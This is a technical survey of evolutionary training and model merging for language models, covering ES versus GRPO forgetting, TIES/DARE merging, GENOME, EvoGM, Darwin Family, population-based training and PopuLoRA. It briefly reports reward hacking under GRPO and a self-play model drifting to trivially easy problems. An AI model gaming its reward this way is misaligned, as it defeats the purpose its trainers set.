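Improving a model on one task can damage it on others. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown with ES and with GRPO, and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. HellaSwag accuracy stayed level with GRPO. With ES, it kept falling even after Countdown accuracy had almost stopped rising at about 200 rounds, and ended about 10% below its best.

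After 500 rounds, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far from their original values as GRPO had. GRPO left roughly 95% of the weights almost unchanged, while ES changed nearly all of them.

The update formula suggests why. Each step in Gan and Isola's ES runs uses scores from only 30 variants, which provide little information about billions of weights, so most of the step is noise. With their step size of 0.0005, one step moves a typical weight by about 0.00009. If successive steps are mostly unrelated, 500 of them add up to about 0.002, which is as much noise as RandOpt adds on purpose. If so, a larger population should cause less forgetting, because averaging over more variants cancels more of the noise. Abdi and colleagues also expect larger populations to give steadier results.

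Their evidence on forgetting comes from one small model and one test of older abilities. In contrast, when Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers, ES changed the model's outputs less than GRPO did for a similar reward and was less prone to reward hacking. Weights can change a lot without changing behaviour much, since much of the movement may be in directions that hardly affect the output.

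It's also unclear why GRPO forgets so little. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) describes two proposed explanations from earlier research. One is that forgetting depends on how far a model's outputs drift from those of the original. The other is that GRPO forgets little because it trains on answers the model has just written. ES also scores fresh answers from its variants, but it uses the scores only to decide how much each variant's random changes count toward the update. It doesn't work out which weights produced a good answer.

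## Merging models as recombination

Random noise finds useful changes only by chance. Merging combines the weights of models that have already learned something from fine-tuning into one new model. Merging a model that is good at mathematics with one that is good at Japanese can produce a child model that does mathematics in Japanese, and the child can beat both parents in a single attempt, without voting. But the best-documented gains come from joining abilities that the parents already had. There is little evidence that any child reasons in a way its parents couldn't, and some of the largest published gains come from several merged models voting together.

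### Why weights can be averaged

Averaging two separately trained networks usually ruins both. Take a tiny network with two hidden units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The first unit receives $x$, the second receives $-x$, and the network adds their outputs:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x) = |x|$$

A second network has the same two units in the opposite order, so it also computes $|x|$. The input weights are 1 and −1 in the first network and −1 and 1 in the second. Both averages are 0, so the merged network outputs 0 for every number.

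Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, point out that a network with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units each has $(n!)^L$ arrangements of its units that compute exactly the same function. Two networks trained from different random starting points will almost never end up with matching arrangements. Variants of one base model do match, because they start with the same units in the same places and fine-tuning changes the weights too little to reassign them.

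A model's loss measures how badly it predicts. On the straight line between the weights of two variants, the loss usually stays close to that of the worse variant or below it, a property known as linear mode connectivity. For a smooth loss $\mathcal{L}$, Song and Zheng give a limit on how much worse the average of two models can be than the models themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}\left(\frac{\theta_1 + \theta_2}{2}\right) - \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_2)}{2} \leq \frac{\beta}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1 - \theta_2\rVert^2$$

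The constant $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Halving the distance between the two models cuts the maximum harm from averaging them to a quarter, which is why a shared base model and light fine-tuning help so much by keeping the models close together. The formula limits the harm from averaging but gives no reason to expect a benefit.

Song and Zheng cite Lubana and colleagues' (2023) finding that a low-loss straight line between two networks' weights implies that the networks work in similar ways. Networks that rely on different features can't be joined like this. If the same holds for reasoning, variants with very different heuristics may be the hardest to merge, even though a breeder would most want to cross them.

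### Task arithmetic, TIES and DARE

Task arithmetic merges models by adding their task vectors to the base model. With $\tau_k$ for the task vector of model $k$ and $\lambda_k$ for the weight it receives, the merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_k \lambda_k \tau_k$$

Merging two models with $\lambda = 0.5$ for each gives their plain average. The changes from different models can interfere with each other. If mathematics training raised a weight by 0.04 and Japanese training lowered it by 0.03, the sum is a change of 0.01, which may suit neither ability. A model whose training barely changed that weight is also a problem, because including it in an average dilutes the important changes from the other models.

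Yadav and colleagues designed TIES-Merging (2023) to reduce both kinds of interference. It first sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero. For each weight $j$, it then adds up the remaining changes $\hat{\tau}_{k,j}$ and takes the sign of the total, $s_j$. Finally it averages only the changes that have this sign. If $A_j$ is the set of models whose change agrees with $s_j$, the merged change is

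$$\tau_j = \frac{1}{|A_j|}\sum_{k \in A_j}\hat{\tau}_{k,j}, \qquad s_j = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_k \hat{\tau}_{k,j}\right)$$

Suppose fine-tuning changed one weight by +0.040, +0.020, −0.030 and +0.001 in four models. TIES drops the last change because it is too small. The other three add up to +0.030, which is positive, so TIES discards the negative change and averages the two positive ones to get +0.030. A plain average of all four would be about +0.008.

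DARE, which Yu and colleagues published in 2024, deletes changes at random. For each weight it draws a number $m$ that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, deletes the change if $m$ is 1, and enlarges the changes that are left:

$$\hat{\tau}_k = \frac{(1 - m_k) \odot \tau_k}{1 - p}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means weight-by-weight multiplication. With $p = 0.9$, each change has a 10% chance of being kept and is multiplied by ten if it is, so its expected value stays the same. When two models change the same weight, both changes are kept only 1% of the time. DARE relies on fine-tuning having spread redundant changes over many weights, and it tends to damage models that have been fine-tuned very heavily. People often apply DARE and then TIES.

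These rules use only the signs and sizes of the changes to the weights, without accounting for what each weight does. Someone still has to choose how much of each model to use and how many changes to delete, and the result can depend heavily on those choices.

### Evolving a recipe for mathematics in Japanese

In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025) used an evolutionary algorithm to make these choices. They started from three public models derived from Mistral-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters: Shisa Gamma, a Japanese model, and WizardMath and Abel, both English mathematics models. A recipe for merging them with DARE and TIES consisted of six numbers, two for each parent: its mixing weight and the share of its changes to keep.

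The algorithm, CMA-ES, samples a few recipes from a normal distribution centred on its current estimate and scores the model that each recipe produces. It then shifts and reshapes the distribution to favour the recipes that scored well. Each model's score was its accuracy on 1,069 GSM8K problems translated into Japanese. After 1,000 trials, Akiba and colleagues tested the best recipe on 250 other translated problems. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

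| Model | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, the base model | 2.0 |
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese) | 9.6 |
| WizardMath (mathematics) | 18.4 |
| Abel (mathematics) | 30.0 |
| DARE and TIES with standard settings | 35.2 |
| Best parent after fine-tuning on the 1,069 problems | 43.2 |
| Evolved mixing weights | 52.0 |
| Evolved layer order | 36.4 |
| Evolved mixing weights, then layer order | 55.2 |

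These are all single models making a single attempt, so voting played no part. The test problems were separate from those used for selection, so lucky selection doesn't explain the results either. With the same merging method, the evolved settings scored 17 points higher than the standard ones. The search was also fairly robust to unsuitable models. When Akiba and colleagues added eight irrelevant models, such as a Spanish one and a biomedical one, the score from a slightly modified version of the search fell from 50.0% to 40.8%, which was still higher than every parent's score.

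A chart of the 250 test problems shows several that, by the scoring rule, the merged models solved and all three parents missed. But the rule gave no credit for correct solutions in English. The test problems are translated from GSM8K, and WizardMath, one of the parents, solves 83.2% of GSM8K in English. The best merged model solves a smaller share of the translated problems in Japanese.

Akiba and colleagues examined the solutions in a similar experiment with two 13-billion-parameter parents. In some of the cases where the child beat its mathematics parent, the parent reasoned correctly but in English, and the child switched to Japanese. In others, the parent reasoned in Japanese but misunderstood the problem or made a mistake, and the child mostly avoided these errors. The second kind is a real improvement in solving Japanese problems, probably from better reading. Neither kind shows a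 new heuristic. Each model attempted each problem only once, always outputting its most likely words, so a parent's failure doesn't show that it could never have solved the problem.

Their other method leaves the weights unchanged and changes the order of the layers. Text might pass through most of one model and then alternate between layers of both. Akiba and colleagues lined up the two models' layers, 64 in total, and used three copies of that sequence to make 192 slots. The algorithm could switch each slot on or off, which gave $2^{192}$ possible paths. It also evolved scaling factors for the signals passing between layers that weren't originally neighbours. Without those factors, the best layered model scored more than 20 points lower.

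Reordering layers alone gained 6.4 points over the best parent. Adding reordering to the evolved weights gained 3.2 points, or eight problems out of 250, which could be chance. Part of the benefit came from removing a harmful layer. In the 13-billion-parameter experiment, the evolved path skipped layer 30 of the mathematics model, and deleting that layer from the original model raised its score from 8% to 10%.

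### Breeding the weights themselves

In Akiba and colleagues' search for mixing weights, only the recipe evolves. Every trial merges the same three parents, and a good child never becomes a parent. GENOME, the method of Zhang and colleagues, breeds from the children. Its ten founders are LoRA adapters on gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model already tuned to follow instructions. Each adapter had trained on a different part of a public dataset, such as code, scientific papers or worked solutions. With $w$ for an adapter's weights and $f$ for its accuracy on 200 problems, the method works as follows:

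1. To make the first generation, it repeatedly picks two founders $a$ and $b$ and blends them as $t\,w_a + (1-t)\,w_b$, with $t$ drawn at random between 0 and 1, until it has ten variants.
2. For crossover, it draws two parents with probabilities proportional to their fitness and blends them with $t = f_1/(f_1 + f_2)$. The crossover rate is 0.3.
3. For mutation, each variant has a 30% chance of being picked. In a picked variant, each weight has a 20% chance of receiving random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.
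4. For selection, it keeps the top fraction and fills the other places by a fitness-weighted draw.

It repeats steps 2 to 4 for ten rounds and returns the best single model. Fitness has a mild effect on crossover. If one parent scores 50% and the other 40%, the first contributes 56% of the child's weights and is only 1.25 times as likely to be drawn as the second. Most of the selection pressure therefore comes from keeping the top fraction.

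GENOME+ adds succession and a vote. For succession, each variant $i$ carries an "experience" vector $e_i$, a direction in which to move its weights. Every round updates this vector using those of the best variant so far ($e_g$), the best in the current round ($e_c$) and the worst so far ($e_w$). With the published settings, the update works out to about

$$e_i \leftarrow 0.45\,e_i + 0.14\,e_g + 0.14\,e_c - 0.07\,e_w$$

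The program then adds 0.95 times the new vector to the variant's weights. The idea comes from Model Swarms (Feng et al., 2024), which has no crossover. It treats each model as a particle in a swarm, drawn towards its own best position and the swarm's best, and pushed away from the worst.

The three fittest variants do the voting. On tasks without a single short answer, GENOME+ picks the output most similar to the other two.

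### What the vote adds

On GSM8K, the best founder solved 40.80% of the problems, GENOME's single model solved 49.34%, and GENOME+ solved 51.24%. The single model's gain of 8.5 points is much larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 2 points. Zhang and colleagues also tested GENOME+ without its vote, so the performance of one evolved model can be distinguished from that of three models voting. In the table, MGSM is a multilingual version of GSM8K, DROP tests reading comprehension and often requires counting or arithmetic, MMLU-Pro covers academic subjects, and EmoryNLP tests whether a model can identify the emotion in a line of dialogue.

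| Test | Best founder | GENOME, one model | GENOME+ without vote | GENOME+ with vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.80 | 49.34 | 48.46 | 51.24 |
| MGSM | 30.22 | 37.19 | 32.51 | 39.55 |
| DROP | 30.40 | 35.28 | 37.00 | 47.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | 26.57 | 27.77 | 28.81 | 30.98 |
| EmoryNLP | 32.53 | 34.97 | 34.76 | 38.81 |
| Average | 32.1 | 36.9 | 36.3 | 41.5 |

The single model accounts for about half of the total gain. Without the vote, GENOME+ does no better than GENOME on average, so succession doesn't seem to produce a better single model. Succession may make the voting models complement each other better, since removing it and keeping the vote lowers the DROP score from 47.06% to 40.22%.

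The headline gain of 54.8% is the relative gain on DROP with voting, from 30.40% to 47.06%. The single GENOME model's relative gain on the same test is 16%. A second headline figure, a 36% gain on a set of logic puzzles called BBH, has no reliable baseline because four entries in the BBH column, including the best founder's, exactly match those in the MGSM column. The mistake is in both the 2025 preprint and the 2026 ACL conference version.

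Voting without evolution isn't enough. A vote among the three best founders solved 42.45% of GSM8K problems, and on DROP it did worse than the best founder alone. Evolution therefore improves the models that vote. The experiments don't include a vote over three answers from the single evolved model, which would show whether voting across the population adds anything beyond repeated sampling.

Zhang and colleagues split MMLU-Pro into knowledge subjects, such as law and history, and reasoning subjects, such as mathematics and physics. GENOME+ gained 1.2 points over the best founder on knowledge and 5.5 on reasoning. More than half of the reasoning gain depends on the additions in GENOME+, since the single GENOME model gained only 2.0 points on reasoning and lost 0.4 on knowledge. The larger gain on reasoning subjects also doesn't establish that reasoning improved. Recombining adapters can't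 supply facts that none of them has, so knowledge scores would likely rise less even if the reasoning gain came from fewer slips.

The ablations, in which Zhang and colleagues removed one operation at a time, all concern GENOME+ with its vote.

| Change to GENOME+ | Average relative loss, preprint (3 tests) | Average relative loss, ACL version (6 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 14.68% | 10.57% |
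| No vote | 11.27% | 11.47% |
| No crossover | 3.65% | 4.23% |
| No mutation | 4.72% | 3.95% |

Crossover appears to matter little. Removing crossover and mutation together lowered performance by 12.47% in the ACL version, but in 500 further runs on MMLU-Pro with different settings, raising the crossover rate from 0.1 to 1.0 improved the single model by only about half a percentage point, and more mutation made it slightly worse. However, varying the crossover rate understates the effect of recombination, because the first generation already consists of blended founders.

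Part of the gain may come from answer format. The prompts for GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, require a last line beginning with "Answer:". When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 200 questions paired with bare answers, it scored 0 on GSM8K, partly, they think, because the checker couldn't read some answers. They didn't regrade the founders with a more lenient checker. They also don't list a score for the base model, gemma-2-2b-it, so some of the improvement could be recovery of ability that the founders lost when they were trained on narrow data.

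The most encouraging result for reasoning is a transfer test. After evolving on MATH without any GSM8K problems, the single model solved 46.32% of GSM8K, compared with 42.53% for a fitness-weighted average of the founders. Its gains therefore extended beyond the 200 problems that determined its fitness. They could still come from learning to answer in the right format, because both tests use the same prompt.

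### The limit of linear merging

Blending alone can't take a population beyond what its founders span. Suppose two parents are both weighted averages of the founders, with coefficients $a_i$ and $b_i$ that are never negative and add up to 1. Their child is

$$t\sum_i a_i w_i + (1-t)\sum_i b_i w_i = \sum_i \left[t a_i + (1-t) b_i\right] w_i$$

The new coefficients are also never negative and add up to 1, so the child is a weighted average of the founders, as are all its descendants. With two founders, every possible child lies on the line segment between them. With three, the possible children fill a triangle, and with ten they fill a region of at most nine dimensions, however many weights the models have. Repeated blending draws the population towards the middle of this region, which reduces variety. If a weight has the same value in all the founders, it keeps that value in every descendant,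 even if it contributes to unwanted behaviour.

This limits the child's weights but not necessarily its abilities, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights. A child can compute something that neither parent does. For example, the child of the two networks for $|x|$ always outputs 0. A child can also outperform its parents. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned ten founders from Llama-3.1-8B, the best of them solved 24.0% of MATH, and a fitness-weighted average of all ten solved 31.6%. Blending could in principle find better reasoning, but only if it happens to lie inside the triangle, because blending can't search outside it.

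Mutation can take a model outside the space of blends. Noise changes weights in directions that the founders' training did not, but most random directions are useless, and GENOME's ten rounds leave little time for selection to find and build on a useful one. Succession can also take a model outside that space because, according to the preprint, the experience vectors start out random. Extrapolation goes further along the founders' own directions. In Akiba and colleagues' best recipe, the three mixing weights added up to nearly 2, so the merged model amplified what its parents had learned instead of averaging it. Changing the order of the layers produces a different network, which is not a blend at all.

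LoRA introduces a complication, because an adapter's correction is the product $BA$. GENOME's formula, taken literally, averages the stored matrices and not their products. An equal blend of two parents then gives

$$\frac{B_1 + B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1 + A_2}{2} = \frac{B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1}{4}$$

Each parent's correction shrinks to a quarter of its size, and the last two terms are corrections that no training produced. GENOME's children are therefore blends of the founders' stored numbers but not of their full weights. The ablations don't show whether the extra terms help or hurt.

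### EvoGM

Most evolutionary methods propose new candidates at random. *EvoGM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains two small networks to propose them. It keeps a record of every set of mixing coefficients it has tried and labels the top 30% winners and the rest losers. One network learns to turn losing coefficients into winning ones, and the other learns the reverse. Training penalises the networks if applying one and then the other doesn't recover the original coefficients, which discourages the first network from turning every loser into the same winner. The first network then proposes new coefficients.

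After a few iterations, the best merged models replace the original experts and the search begins again. This is closer to breeding than Akiba and colleagues' search, because the best merged models become the parents of the next round. The coefficients can be negative, so EvoGM can subtract what an expert learned as well as add it. But every new expert combines the original task vectors, so later rounds still search the space those vectors span.

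In four repeated runs with ten experts made from Qwen2.5-1.5B, EvoGM averaged 42.1% over eight tests. PSO-Merging, another swarm method, averaged 40.2%, and Model Swarms averaged 38.7%. The differences in these averages are larger than chance would explain. On GSM8K, the three methods scored 44.1%, 36.8% and 33.0% respectively. All these scores are for single models without voting.

The starting scores are suspiciously low, though. Jiang and colleagues measured 15.5% on GSM8K for the original Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas Gan and Isola measured 58.8% for a model with the same name. The larger and newer Qwen3-8B scored only 12.5%, and EvoGM raised it to 65.5%. An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be worse at grade-school arithmetic than its much smaller predecessor. Differences in prompts, answer formats or model versions probably explain most of this, so much of the gain over the original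 model may come from getting it to answer properly. On Qwen3-8B, EvoGM averaged 60.3% over the eight tests, compared with 60.0% for the best single expert.

The advantage also shrinks when one merged model must handle all eight tests at once. The published averages for this setting combine the test scores with the scores used to guide the search. The test scores alone average 35.5% for EvoGM, 34.9% for CMA-ES and 34.7% for task arithmetic, which involves no evolution.

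### Darwin Family

*Darwin Family* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies merging to much stronger models. The main example merges Qwen3.5-27B with a version of it trained on reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. Fourteen numbers describe each recipe, including separate mixing ratios for the attention layers, which relate words to one another, and the feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation. The method also runs 123 sample questions through both models to estimate which parts of each matter for reasoning. One of the fourteen numbers controls how strongly these estimates influence the merge.

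The child scored 86.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Its parents scored 85.5% and 86.2%, and merging them by simple averaging gave 86.1%. The child's gain over the better parent is therefore only one or two questions. Kim and colleagues repeated the test thirty times, which gives a precise score on those 198 questions but doesn't show that the child would do better than its parents on others. The final stage of the search also chose among merged models by their scores on reasoning benchmarks that the paper doesn't name. If GPQA Diamond was one of them, the child's small lead could be luck.

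A merged model could also score well from memory if a parent's training data included the test questions, a problem known as contamination. Akiba and colleagues avoided the GSM8K training problems because public mathematics models had trained on them. Zhang and colleagues state that their test sets don't overlap with the data used to train their founders. Kim and colleagues report no such check, although one of their parent models learned from another company's model, whose training data they couldn't inspect.

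The evolved recipes may be more informative than the score. At all three model sizes the paper lists, the search took most of the attention layers from the original model and most of the feed-forward layers from the one trained on reasoning, which could indicate where the useful changes from reasoning training are. Second-generation breeding has weaker support. The paper's main example is a 4-billion-parameter model whose 85.0% score on GPQA Diamond came from a vote over eight answers.

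Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that merging can't recover a skill that both parents lack. They report little benefit from crossing parents with similar strengths and mistakes.

### Whether a cheaper search would do

Search can greatly improve a merged model. In the Japanese experiment, evolved settings scored 17 points higher than standard ones. The gain is smaller when a simple merge already works. On MATH with Llama-3.1-8B, the fitness-weighted average reached 31.6% and GENOME's single model 32.65%, so ten rounds of breeding added about one point. On DROP, the same average scored 34.1%, far below the best founder's 50.0%, while GENOME reached 56.2%. Much of the benefit of search may come from avoiding bad merges.

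It is also doubtful that breeding the weights works better than tuning a few mixing coefficients. MERGE3 (Mencattini et al., 2025) evolves only the coefficients. On the five tests in the GENOME table above, an adapted version of MERGE3 averaged 36.0% with a single model, against 36.9% for GENOME. On GSM8K the gap was 1.3 points, less than the variation between GENOME's runs.

The amount of computation evolution needs is a reason to look for alternatives. Akiba and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on 1,069 problems, which required about a million written solutions. EvoGM's search on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B tested 160 candidates on 200 problems each, or 32,000 solutions. Bayesian optimisation might need fewer still, because it suits problems with few settings and tests that take a lot of computation, and a merging recipe may have only six or ten numbers. Cendra and colleagues had used it successfully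 on random noise, in a harder space of 64 directions. But GENOME, EvoGM and Darwin Family were not compared with it, so it is unclear whether it would match evolution at merging.

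## Copying the winners: population-based training and self-play

In GENOME, training stops before breeding starts. Population-based training instead keeps every member of the population learning and periodically replaces the worst members with copies of the best, so selection spreads the improvements made in training. Experiments that switch the copying off show that it raises the average member much more reliably than the best one. Copying too often can also fill the population with early leaders that stop improving. PopuLoRA, which applies the method to language models that write problems for each other, scores well, but a single pair of models trained without selection scores about as well on average.

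### Train, rank, overwrite, perturb

Training a network requires settings that training itself doesn't adjust, known as hyperparameters. One of the most important is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The simplest way to choose settings is random search: train many networks with randomly chosen settings and keep the best. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, let the networks share their progress while they are still training:

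1. Train all the networks in parallel, each with its own settings.
2. Score and rank them.
3. Overwrite each network in the bottom fifth with the weights and settings of one drawn at random from the top fifth.
4. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and go back to step 1 without resetting the weights.

The score in step 2 can differ from the quantity that training improves. In one experiment, the networks learned to translate English into German by predicting words, while selection used BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. Population-based training reached a BLEU score of 22.65 on the test set, compared with 22.30 for heavily hand-tuned settings.

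Copying raises the population's average but doesn't directly improve its best network. Suppose four networks solve 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of a set of problems. Overwriting the worst with the best raises the average from 55% to 62.5%, but the best network still solves 70%. Two networks now continue training from the best network's weights, so there are two chances to exceed 70%. In the Price equation, copying provides the selection term, and learning between rounds makes the transmission term positive.

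Jaderberg and colleagues tested the method on 15 games set in 3D worlds, with 40 agents (networks that choose actions) per game. The best agents averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for random search with the same number of agents. On four of the games, they also used 20 agents to test copying only the weights or only the settings. Copying weights alone helped on two games and hurt on the other two, and copying settings alone helped on only one. Copying both beat random search on all four, which suggests that good weights and good settings are most useful together.

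Copying also lets other agents benefit when one finds a good strategy early by chance. But an overwritten agent loses everything it had learned, including any solutions that no other agent had found. In human culture, by contrast, a person who learns a neighbour's technique usually keeps their own skills. When Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two of their experiments, all the final networks in each tree descended from a single starting network, although several other lineages had survived for a long time.

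### When early leaders take over

Ranking networks during training favours those that are ahead at that moment. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, measured how much this harms long-term performance on simulated robots. They trained 32 agents to move each of five bodies, and after every million steps of practice they overwrote the worst quarter with copies of the best quarter. They varied the learning rate and a setting that encourages agents to try different actions. The table gives the best agent's score, in reward points, after 50 million and 1 billion steps. The last column is for their own version of the method, MF-PBT.

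| Body | Random search, 50 million | Population-based training, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | Population-based training, 1 billion | MF-PBT, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |

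On Walker2D, a two-legged body, population-based training was well ahead of random search at 50 million steps. Over the next 950 million steps it gained only 48 points, while random search more than doubled its score. Population-based training also had an early advantage on Hopper, but little or none on the other three bodies. By a billion steps, it trailed random search on every body except Hopper.

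Doulazmi and colleagues describe two ways population-based training can go wrong. In hyperparameter collapse, selection drives the learning rate down too early. A lower rate usually raises the score at once, because the agent refines what it is already doing, but it also makes a different and better solution harder to reach. If the program ranks agents after every million steps, those with lower rates win and get copied, and the next round favours even lower rates. One population trained on Humanoid stopped improving after 340 million steps. Agents on this task can get stuck in several poor gaits, such as running on one leg, because any change of gait lowers the score before raising it.

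The other failure is diversity collapse, as repeated cloning leaves all the agents refining the same solution.

To separate the effect of copying weights from that of changing settings, Doulazmi and colleagues gave all the agents the same default settings throughout training and copied only weights. The learning rate couldn't collapse, so if the population did worse than 32 agents training independently, copying was the cause. It did do worse on some bodies. But on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, copying only weights beat training independently, and the population's performance dropped once its settings could change. The failure on Walker2D, the most dramatic in the table, was therefore probably due mostly to the settings.

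A larger population does not reliably fix the problem. Increasing it from 32 agents to 64 worsened the result on Humanoid, and increasing it to 80 helped greatly on Hopper but not enough on Walker2D. Saving past champions and returning them to the population also helped on Hopper, but on Humanoid the saved champions were soon all stuck in the same dead end.

Less frequent copying worked better. The best interval was 50 million steps on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah, and most of the slower schedules beat random search. Some copying evidently helps, but the right interval depends on the task, and a slow schedule keeps poor agents in the population longer early in training.

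MF-PBT avoids having to choose. It splits the 32 agents into four groups of eight, which rank and copy their members every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. When a group's turn comes, its two worst agents become altered copies of its two best, as usual. The next two from the bottom can give way to better agents from other groups, under a rule that depends on the direction of travel:

- An agent that moves from a slower group to a faster one brings both its weights and its settings. If an agent from a slow group is ahead, the fast group has probably got stuck, and needs a new starting point.
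- An agent that moves from a faster group to a slower one brings only its weights, and takes its settings from the slow group's best agent. A learning rate that fell for the sake of a quick gain therefore can't spread to the slow group.

MF-PBT had the best score on all five bodies at both 50 million and 1 billion steps. It did worse when settings moved in both directions or when the groups didn't exchange agents.

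An earlier remedy, FIRE PBT, keeps one ordinary group of networks and scores the members of its other groups on how quickly they can improve. To score a member, FIRE PBT copies its weights into an extra network, gives that network the settings of the best network in the next group, which favours shorter-term gains, and trains it for a while. The faster the extra network's accuracy rises, the higher the member's fitness. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, found that ordinary population-based training cut the learning rate too soon when networks learned to recognise photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Networks trained on the schedule it produced reached 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a schedule tuned by hand and 76.5% for FIRE PBT.

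FIRE PBT assumes that, of two equally good networks with similar settings, the one improving faster will finish ahead. MF-PBT doesn't make this assumption and instead waits longer before comparing networks. Doulazmi and colleagues didn't test the two methods against each other, partly because FIRE PBT had no public code.

Short-sighted selection could also affect how a language model learns to reason. A variant that starts checking its answers might score lower at first, for example because its longer solutions exceed the length limit. If the program ranked the variants every few updates, it could overwrite this one before checking raised its score. These experiments on robots and images make that plausible but don't test it in language models.

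### PopuLoRA: variants that set each other's problems

Reinforcement learning on verifiable problems needs a supply of problems at the right difficulty, and people have to collect most of them. Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), a 2025 method, has one language model both write and solve programming problems, with a Python interpreter as the verifier. The model must work out a program's output from its input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. In one problem of the first kind, the program sorts a list of numbers and adds to each number the sum of its digits, so the correct output for 12 and 5 is 10 and 15.

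Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026), in *PopuLoRA*, found that a single model that both writes and solves problems ends up writing easy ones. It learns to write problems that it can reliably format correctly and solve, and then has little left to learn from them. The most trivial problem they found at step 100 was a function that multiplied a number by three.

PopuLoRA gives the two roles to different variants. Four teacher adapters write problems and four student adapters solve them, all on one frozen copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model. A student's reward for each attempt is

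$$R_{\text{student}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -0.5 & \text{if it is wrong but in the right format} \\ -1 & \text{if the format is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The teacher's reward depends on $\rho$, the share of the student's attempts at the problem that succeed:

$$R_{\text{teacher}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the program is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if } \rho = 0 \\ 1 - \rho & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

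A program is invalid if it doesn't run or if it can give different outputs for the same input. Teachers get zero for unsolved problems, so they gain nothing by writing impossible ones.

Each student makes eight attempts at a problem, so the highest possible reward for a teacher is 0.875, when exactly one attempt succeeds. One success fewer and the reward is zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the teacher can expect

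$$\mathrm{E}[R_{\text{teacher}}] = (1 - p) - (1 - p)^8$$

The last term removes the reward of 1 that the teacher would otherwise get when all eight attempts fail. The expected reward is highest, at about 0.65, when $p$ is about 0.26. It is about 0.50 for a problem that the student solves half the time, and about 0.29 for one that it solves 5% of the time. Teachers therefore get the most reward from problems that their student solves roughly a quarter of the time, and these problems have to get harder as the student improves.

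At each training step, PopuLoRA pairs every teacher with a student. The teacher writes 72 problems, 24 of each kind, and the student attempts the valid ones. Reinforcement learning then updates both adapters. PopuLoRA chooses the pairs using TrueSkill, a rating system for head-to-head games that estimates each adapter's skill $\mu$ and the uncertainty $\sigma$ of that estimate. A teacher wins a match if the student solves fewer of its problems than the ratings predict, and otherwise the student wins. Evenly matched pairs meet most often because a teacher learns little from a student that solves everything or nothing.

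Every ten steps, PopuLoRA ranks the teachers and the students separately by a cautious estimate of skill, $\mu - k\sigma$, where $k$ is a constant. It then replaces the weakest quarter of each group, here one teacher and one student, with children of the top-ranked adapters, made by mutation or crossover. In a separate test, such children needed 10 to 20 steps of training to get back to their parents' level, so a new child may face the next round of replacement before it has recovered.

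In this scheme, a model's fitness depends on the rest of the population. An unchanged teacher's rating can rise if the students get worse, and students can improve greatly while their ratings stay level if the teachers improve just as fast. Creus Castanyer and colleagues saw the lead pass back and forth between the two groups throughout training, which they interpret as an arms race. But a population could also cycle, with students forgetting how to solve one kind of problem while they learn another, and teachers then returning to the first kind. Ratings within the population can't distinguish cycling from progress, so the evidence has to come from fixed tests.

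### What selection adds to PopuLoRA

The eight adapters averaged 27.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming contest problems, compared with 17.3% for a single model trained with AZR. On MATH-500 they averaged 69.8%, compared with 59.4% for the single model, although they had trained only on code. Each model made one attempt per problem, so these scores don't involve voting.

The detailed results in the appendix are less favorable than those in the main text and don't match them. They also include a run with just one teacher and one student. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by students from the two runs, the single AZR model and the original model.

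| Test | Original model | One model in both roles | One teacher, one student | Four teachers, four students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 14.3 | 16.5 | 17.3 | 27.4 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 79.3 | 79.0 | 82.9 | 80.2 |
| MATH-500 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 73.8 | 70.0 |
| GSM8K | 83.8 | 85.6 | 89.5 | 84.6 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 23.7 | 31.3 | 36.4 | 35.1 |
| Average of ten tests | 38.8 | 42.3 | 45.4 | 45.5 |

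By these figures, the population leads the single model on MATH-500 by 4.5 points, not 10.4. The single model's score on that test has a standard deviation of 6.1 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The single model is ahead on GSM8K and on the 2024 AIME competition problems, where it scores 8.3% to the population's 5.8%. The main text nevertheless reports that the population won on every mathematics test.

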